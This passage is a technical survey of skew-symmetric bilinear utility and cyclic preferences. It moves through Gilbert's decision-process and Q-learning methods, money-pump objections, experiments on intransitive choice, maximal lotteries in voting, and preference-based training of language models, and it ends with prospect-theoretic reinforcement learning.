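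| At least €2,700 | 1 | question 6 | question 7 | question 5 | question 8 |

A contestant who maximizes expected winnings saves the lifelines for the large prizes and risks an early exit. Under probabilistic dominance, the contestant uses at least two lifelines by question 5 to secure the €1,800 and then stops with €2,700 or €3,600. Only probabilistic dominance produces a mixture of plans. For the mixture to be optimal, its three plans must either tie with one another or form a cycle, and their uneven weights suggest a cycle. Gilbert also gives the equivalent randomized policy, in which the contestant randomly chooses at question 5 whether to ask the audience as well as a friend. If the audience lifeline remains, a second random choice at question 7 determines when to use it.

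In the simpler model, the probabilistic-dominance policy wins at least as much as the policy that maximizes expected winnings 75% of the time, and strictly more 44% of the time. It wins less 25% of the time, so the intensity of preference for it is 0.19. In the more detailed model, it wins at least as much 70% of the time and strictly more 48% of the time, an intensity of 0.18. Its average winnings are lower in both models. The policy that maximizes expected winnings averages €2,387 in the simpler model and €1,717 in the detailed one, helped by rare but very large prizes.

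Adding wealth increased the number of states from 9 to 33 in the simpler model and from 136 to 496 in the detailed one. In the detailed model, the computation took one round for expected winnings and for the €2,700 target, three for the risk-averse rule and eight for probabilistic dominance. The first two took only one round because they are forms of expected utility, for which the same policy is a best response to every rival policy. The times ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 seconds on an ordinary computer, so the extra rounds added little time.

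Gilbert ran preliminary tests of probabilistic dominance in two other settings. In randomly generated grid worlds with 100 to 400 states, adding wealth to the state increased the number of states to thousands or tens of thousands, and the computation took from a few seconds to half an hour. A model of cancer trials grew only from 5,078 states to 5,129 and took about two minutes. Computation time therefore depends heavily on how many wealth levels can occur in each state.

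### Learning when the model is unknown

All these methods require the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience without knowing them. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) proposes SSB Q-learning for this case. It adapts fictitious play, an older game-solving method in which a player always chooses the best response to the average of all past play.

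In the dice problem, a player who starts with B next throws A, the best response to B. The player keeps throwing A until it makes up more than 10/13 of the record, when C does better against the record than A does. The player therefore throws B once and A four times before switching to C. As the record grows, its proportions approach those of the optimal mixture.

The learning agent needs to store only the frequency of each final state, not its past policies, because these frequencies determine the reward φ for the next best response. It learns that response with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of every action in every state and corrects the estimate after each step. The rewards change whenever the frequencies do, so Gilbert and colleagues update the frequencies more and more slowly relative to the reward estimates, which gives the estimates time to adjust.

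They proved that the recorded frequencies converge, with probability 1, to those of an SSB-optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To ensure this, the agent acts at random in a small fraction of episodes and leaves them out of the record. When the random episodes are counted too, the agent prefers no other policy to its own behavior by more than that fraction times the largest possible intensity of preference.

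The guarantee applies to the whole series of episodes. Apart from the random episodes, the agent follows one deterministic policy at a time, so a user who stopped training and kept only the latest policy would have a single die. The proof also doesn't establish how long learning takes. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein showed in 2010 that fictitious play can need exponentially many rounds in symmetric games before it first plays an optimal strategy.

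Gilbert and colleagues tested the algorithm on the dice, the quiz, a nine-state grid with cyclic preferences over three exits, and a car race against the clock. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with random actions in 10% of episodes. In all four problems, the strongest preference for any rival policy was well below the theoretical limit of 0.1.

In the race, driving faster raises the risk of leaving the track and being eliminated. Ordinary Q-learning needs a numerical penalty for elimination, but probabilistic dominance needs only a ranking of the results, in which a faster finish beats a slower one and any finish beats elimination. The SSB agent was eliminated in 41% of races and finished the rest in 5.29 time units on average. The table compares this agent with ordinary Q-learning under three penalties.

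| Penalty for elimination | Q-learner eliminated | Q-learner's average time | SSB agent wins | Tie | SSB agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 12% | 34% |

With a penalty of 10, the ordinary learner and the SSB agent were almost evenly matched. The SSB agent's practical advantage is that it didn't require a search for that penalty.

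### Comparing steps instead of totals

More recently, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, avoid the augmented MDP by studying "Markov decision contests", in which preferences apply to state-action pairs. To compare two policies, they draw one pair from the long-run behavior of each and average the intensity of preference over all draws. The problem can go on forever, and the agent needs to know only its current state.

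Under a standard condition on the transitions, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some randomized policy of this kind is at least as good as every policy that uses the full history. A linear program finds it in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. For problems too large for that program, they propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, it compares every state and action with the current policy's long-run behavior, then shifts probability toward the actions that lead to better comparisons. After K rounds, it returns a policy that reproduces the average behavior over all rounds. Any other policy is preferred to this one by at most a constant times 1/√K.

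The two approaches represent different preferences, so these results do not replace Gilbert's. In the example with a target of 11, a reward of 7 is enough after a 5 but not after a 2. Comparing single steps cannot capture this unless the state includes wealth, which again requires the larger MDP. Colaço Carr and colleagues also list the complexity of exactly solving Gilbert's version as unknown, although his thesis had given the pseudo-polynomial bound.

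Colaço Carr and colleagues compared Hedged Policy Iteration with Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier algorithm for pairwise preferences, on 13 simulated control tasks. The tasks mostly involved robots and had up to 2,048 steps. In 12 tasks, the confidence interval for the new algorithm's learning efficiency was above the earlier algorithm's or overlapped it. The researchers conclude that their algorithm is significantly more efficient, but overlapping intervals show only that it was not clearly worse. Eleven of the tasks used ordinary rewards, so only two tested cyclic preferences.

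## Objections to cyclic preferences, and the same solution in voting and AI training

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the three dice pay their face value in dollars, and an agent that follows probabilistic dominance owns die A. The trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 10 cents each time. The agent prefers each new die to the one it holds, and such a small fee never changes which die wins because no two of the dice share a number. The agent therefore accepts every offer and ends up with die A again and 30 cents less.

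Decision theorists call this a money pump. The agent ends up with die A minus 30 cents, which loses to die A whenever both show the same number, so the agent itself prefers what it had at the start by 26/36. This is nearly twice its strongest preference between any two dice, yet it would accept the same three offers again.

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gave two replies to the money pump objection. First, the pump involves strategy and deception that go beyond the basic choice, and a sensible person who understood it would be unlikely to take part. Second, the person can also consider mixtures of the three options, and there may be a mixture to which they prefer nothing else.

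The second reply works while the agent still holds the mixture. Suppose the agent owns a ticket for the optimal mixture of A, B and C. The ticket ties with each die, so the agent has no reason to pay to exchange it. For example, it prefers keeping the ticket to exchanging it for die A with a 10-cent fee, by 1/6. But if the ticket then yields die A, the agent prefers C again, and the trader can start the money pump.

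A resolute agent avoids this by comparing whole plans before the first offer. It can keep A, stop at C after one fee, stop at B after two, or go full circle. Its optimal policy mixes the first three plans with probabilities 3/13, 7/13 and 3/13. The agent pays 10 cents on average but never goes full circle, because that plan loses to the mixture by 1/6.

### A pump that works despite foresight

A sophisticated agent can also escape the simple pump if it knows all three offers in advance. It foresees that if it accepted the second swap, it would also accept the third and end up back at A with 30 cents less. It therefore refuses the second swap and keeps C, having paid once for a die it prefers to A.

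Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this defense against the simple pump and presents another that foresight does not stop. The agent again starts with die A and knows the whole sequence:

1. It can pay 10 cents to keep A, which ends the sequence.
2. If it declines, it can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If it declines again, it can swap A for C at no charge.

At the last offer, the agent would take C. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it chooses between ending up with B and paying a fee to have A, so it pays the fee. It could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer. The trader hides nothing, so Fishburn's point about deception does not apply. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1 million.

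A resolute agent would not pay here either. It would decline the first offer, accept B with probability 3/13 and, if it declined B, accept C with probability 7/10. Gustafsson objects that this sometimes requires the agent to keep A when it prefers C and could have it for free. He considers it irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice. If the agent instead changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were at fault. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option that was not in the original problem, and a trader could make that option expensive. He also rejects caring about the plan for its own sake, because the reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

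The disagreement is over the consequentialist view that only the options still available should matter. Gustafsson calls this view decision-tree separability, and defenders of resolute choice reject it. His conclusion is about rationality, not likely losses, and he says that it does not matter how often anyone meets a trader who exploits cyclic preferences. A program that never reconsiders its policy can avoid the loss even if its preferences are irrational, but one that replans after every step cannot rely on this defense.

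*Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump, which works even on agents who use backward induction, as long as the trader persists after a refusal. But the paper questions whether exploitability necessarily proves irrationality.

In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, LaValle and Fishburn (1988) compared choosing directly from all the options with choosing a subset first and then an option from it. The results agree if preferences are transitive, whether or not the agent foresees its second choice, but can differ radically if preferences are cyclic. LaValle and Fishburn defend cyclic preferences, but acknowledge this as an argument for transitivity. Even with transitive preferences, the results can differ when a chance event separates the two choices, as the earlier example with $1,200 showed. Gustafsson accordingly constructs money pumps against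 Allais's pattern of choices too, so his argument also threatens weighted expected utility.

### How an extra option changes the choice

Another objection is that the agent's choice between two options depends on what else is available, which is called menu dependence. With only A and C on offer, the agent always chooses C. When B is added, the agent chooses A with probability 3/13, because always choosing C would now lose to B, and A beats B.

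Critics regard this as irrational because B's presence gives no new information about A or C. Many theories of random choice exclude it. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, show that if a person draws a transitive ranking at random and follows it, their chance of choosing an option from three cannot exceed their chance of choosing it over either of the other two alone. For die A that limit is zero, because A is never chosen over C when only those two are offered.

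A related oddity is that an option can become less likely when it improves. C's weight in the mixture depends on how strongly A beats B. If A beat B with intensity 24/36 instead of 14/36, the ratio of the weights of A, B and C would change from 3:3:7 to 1:1:4. A's probability would fall from 3/13 to 1/6, and C's would rise from 7/13 to 2/3.

Defenders can answer that the agent is consistent if one treats the mixture as its choice. Removing B also removes the mixture that contains B, so the agent has to choose another. Removing an option that has zero probability in the optimal mixture leaves that mixture optimal. Adding an exact copy of A would also change little, since the two copies would share A's 3/13 and the probabilities of B and C would stay the same.

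Another defense is that some goals are comparative. In an example that Butler and Pogrebna take from earlier work, a broker earns a reward for choosing a portfolio that outperforms its rivals. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B yields $3 million for certain, and C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. A broker who relied on transitivity would choose A over C, but C beats A with probability 5/9.

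The example supports cyclic comparisons of portfolios, but the broker need not give up expected utility. If the outcome is winning or losing the reward, a broker who knows the rival portfolio can maximize the probability of winning. Gustafsson makes a similar point about a person whose desire to stay home depends on whether the alternative is Rome or mountaineering. If staying home seems cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, the description of the outcome should include the cowardice.

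*Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys models of cyclic preferences in settings from consumer choice to preferences over time. Fishburn's 1988 book gives an example that involves no competitor. A person might prefer a 90% chance of a 6% raise to an 80% chance of a 7% raise, and keep favoring the better odds as the raise increases in steps to 10%. But they might also prefer a 61% chance of a 10% raise to the original 90% chance of a 6% raise, because the difference in the raises is now large. Fishburn finds this pattern reasonable, though Gustafsson's money pump would still apply to it.

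### Whether people's preferences cycle

People make mistakes, so cyclic choices do not prove that their preferences are cyclic. Fishburn recounts an experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners in pairs. One was the most intelligent, another the best looking and the third the richest, and each beat the next on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction. Random answers would have produced about eight cycles in each direction.

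Evidence about gambles has been harder to interpret. Amos Tversky reported cycles in 1969, but he had selected the eight most intransitive people from a group of 22. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes the later dispute. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed in 1991 that cyclic preferences could explain anomalies in risky choice, but Sopher and Gigliotti repeated their experiments and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the choices.

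Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that a person might also switch between several transitive rankings. Someone who is equally likely to use the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY would choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which requires that these three probabilities add up to no more than 2. In this example, they add up to exactly 2.

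Butler and Pogrebna designed gambles to produce cycles. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to compare the gambles in 11 sets of three, and presented every pair twice with other tasks in between. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes. The table shows four of the sets, with estimates from Birnbaum's (2020) *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*.

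| Prizes in pounds (X; Y; Z) | Cycles, first time | Cycles, second time | Same cycle both times | Birnbaum's estimate for Y over X, X over Z, Z over Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 3; 10, 10, 10; 27, 5, 5 | 59% | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| 9, 9, 3; 6, 6, 6; 16, 4, 4 | 35% | 24% | 12% | 34% |
| 14, 14, 2; 8, 8, 8; 21, 6, 6 | 23% | 30% | 17% | 38% |
| 12, 12, 0; 7, 7, 7; 28, 0, 0 | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

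If people drew a new transitive ranking for each choice, at most 8/27 of their answers, or about 30%, would form cycles. The first set far exceeds that limit. Birnbaum considered the usual tests unreliable, so he used the repeated answers to estimate an error rate for each comparison. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, the first three in the table. Using his model, he estimated that an average of 18% of participants across all 11 sets had the cyclic preferences shown in the last column.

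These cycles run opposite to the cycle that probabilistic dominance predicts. In the first set, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3 and Z beats X with probability 5/9. No participant gave that cycle both times, whereas 26 gave its reverse. The data therefore count against probabilistic dominance as a description of how people choose. They do not refute SSB utility, because the three comparisons in this set have no pair of prizes in common, and φ can assign each pair its own intensity. Because φ is so flexible, fitting the data only weakly supports the theory.

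Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preferences from errors. People tend to answer more slowly and make more errors when they like two options about equally, so a cycle caused by error should usually contain a slow choice. In one existing dataset, participants' usual choices formed cycles in 21% of the possible cases, and 54% of those cycles contained only choices faster than the participant's median. In another, the figures were 15% and 90%. People often accepted slightly less money for slightly better odds in each of several choices, but preferred the first option to the last when comparing them directly.

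Cyclic behavior can also have a different cause. Hazen and Bordley (1991) showed that a suspicious expected-utility maximizer, who treats the possible prizes as evidence about their probabilities, can act as if it had SSB preferences.

### Maximal lotteries

Choices pooled across people can cycle even if nobody's own preferences do. Birnbaum warns that this can mislead experimenters, and it is a long-standing problem in voting. Suppose two people rank X above Y above Z, two others rank Y above Z above X, and a fifth ranks Z above X above Y. X beats Y by three votes to two, Y beats Z by four to one, and Z beats X by three to two.

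To apply SSB utility to the group, let φ(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x minus the share who prefer y. The intensities are 1/5 for X over Y, 3/5 for Y over Z and 1/5 for Z over X. The optimal mixture therefore chooses X with probability 3/5 and Y and Z with probability 1/5 each. On average, no other lottery wins a majority against this one.

Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. Kreweras proposed the rule in the 1960s, and Fishburn studied it in 1984. If one candidate beats every other by majority vote, the rule always chooses that candidate. Otherwise, it uses chance to resolve the cycle, as the SSB-optimal policy does with the dice. A maximal lottery depends only on people's rankings, not on how strongly each person feels.

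Machine learning researchers call the same mixture the "von Neumann winner". Dudík and colleagues used this name in 2015 in work on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Gilbert and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the SSB-optimal solution under probabilistic dominance.

### Training language models on comparisons

Developers often train language models on human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward model that gives each response one score, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The usual reward model assumes that the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

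If the five people above each compare every pair of three responses, X, Y and Z, then X could win five comparisons, Y six and Z four. Because each pair is compared equally often, the usual reward model ranks responses by total wins and puts Y first. Maximizing that reward alone would mean always giving Y, although three of the five people prefer X to Y. The maximal lottery gives Y only one time in five. Y's supporters could reply that four people rank Y first or second, while only three rank X that high, so neither method is fair by every standard.

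Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. They replaced the reward model with one that takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. They looked for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. If φ is the probability that people prefer the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second, this policy is SSB-optimal. They also penalized departures from the starting model, which changes the solution, and tested the method on summarizing text.

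In 2024, Swamy and colleagues developed a self-play method called Self-Play Preference Optimization. The game between policies is symmetric, so a single policy can play against itself. The policy generates several responses, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. The reward therefore changes with the policy, much as the final rewards do in SSB Q-learning.

Language models already sample their words at random, so a mixed policy is easy to implement. But a user sees only one response, and when the pooled preferences cycle as in this example, a majority would prefer another response to that one.

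### What one reward can express

An agent can therefore have an optimal policy without a reward function that ranks all its policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which rankings of policies a reward can reproduce when it depends only on the current state and action. If an agent has several goals, a single reward can reproduce its ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the goals' separate rewards. This excludes most ways of combining goals, such as judging a policy by its worst result on any goal or, except in special cases, putting one goal strictly before another.

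Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about risk. An agent might prefer a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average is 5.5. In general, no reward on the original states and actions can represent such risk aversion, but a reward can represent it if the state also includes wealth.

Enlarging the state does not let a reward function represent cyclic preferences, because the function still gives each policy a single score. It can make the optimal mixture of dice one of the best policies only if it gives every die the same reward, and then each die alone scores as well as the mixture. An agent trained on that reward could learn to always choose die B, even though die A beats it.

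Transitive preferences, like cyclic ones, can require a random policy. In *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2025) study cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. The theory gives each policy one score, so its preferences are transitive. Yet Lepel and Barakat prove that sometimes no deterministic policy is optimal, even when policies can use the full history.

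A simple case shows why. Suppose an agent treats a probability p as if it were √p and values each dollar gained equally. A sure dollar is worth 1, and a 1/16 chance of $4 is also worth 4 × √(1/16) = 1. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it gets at least $1 with probability 17/32 and $4 with probability 1/32. This is worth

1 × √(17/32) + 3 × √(1/32) ≈ 1.26,

so tossing the coin is better than either choice alone, which could not happen under SSB utility.

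Lepel and Barakat also derived a learning algorithm for these preferences and tested it on simulated traffic control and electricity management. The algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect its prospect-theory score, then adjusts the policy accordingly. In their simulations, it handled larger state spaces better than an earlier method that used only the scores of slightly altered policies.
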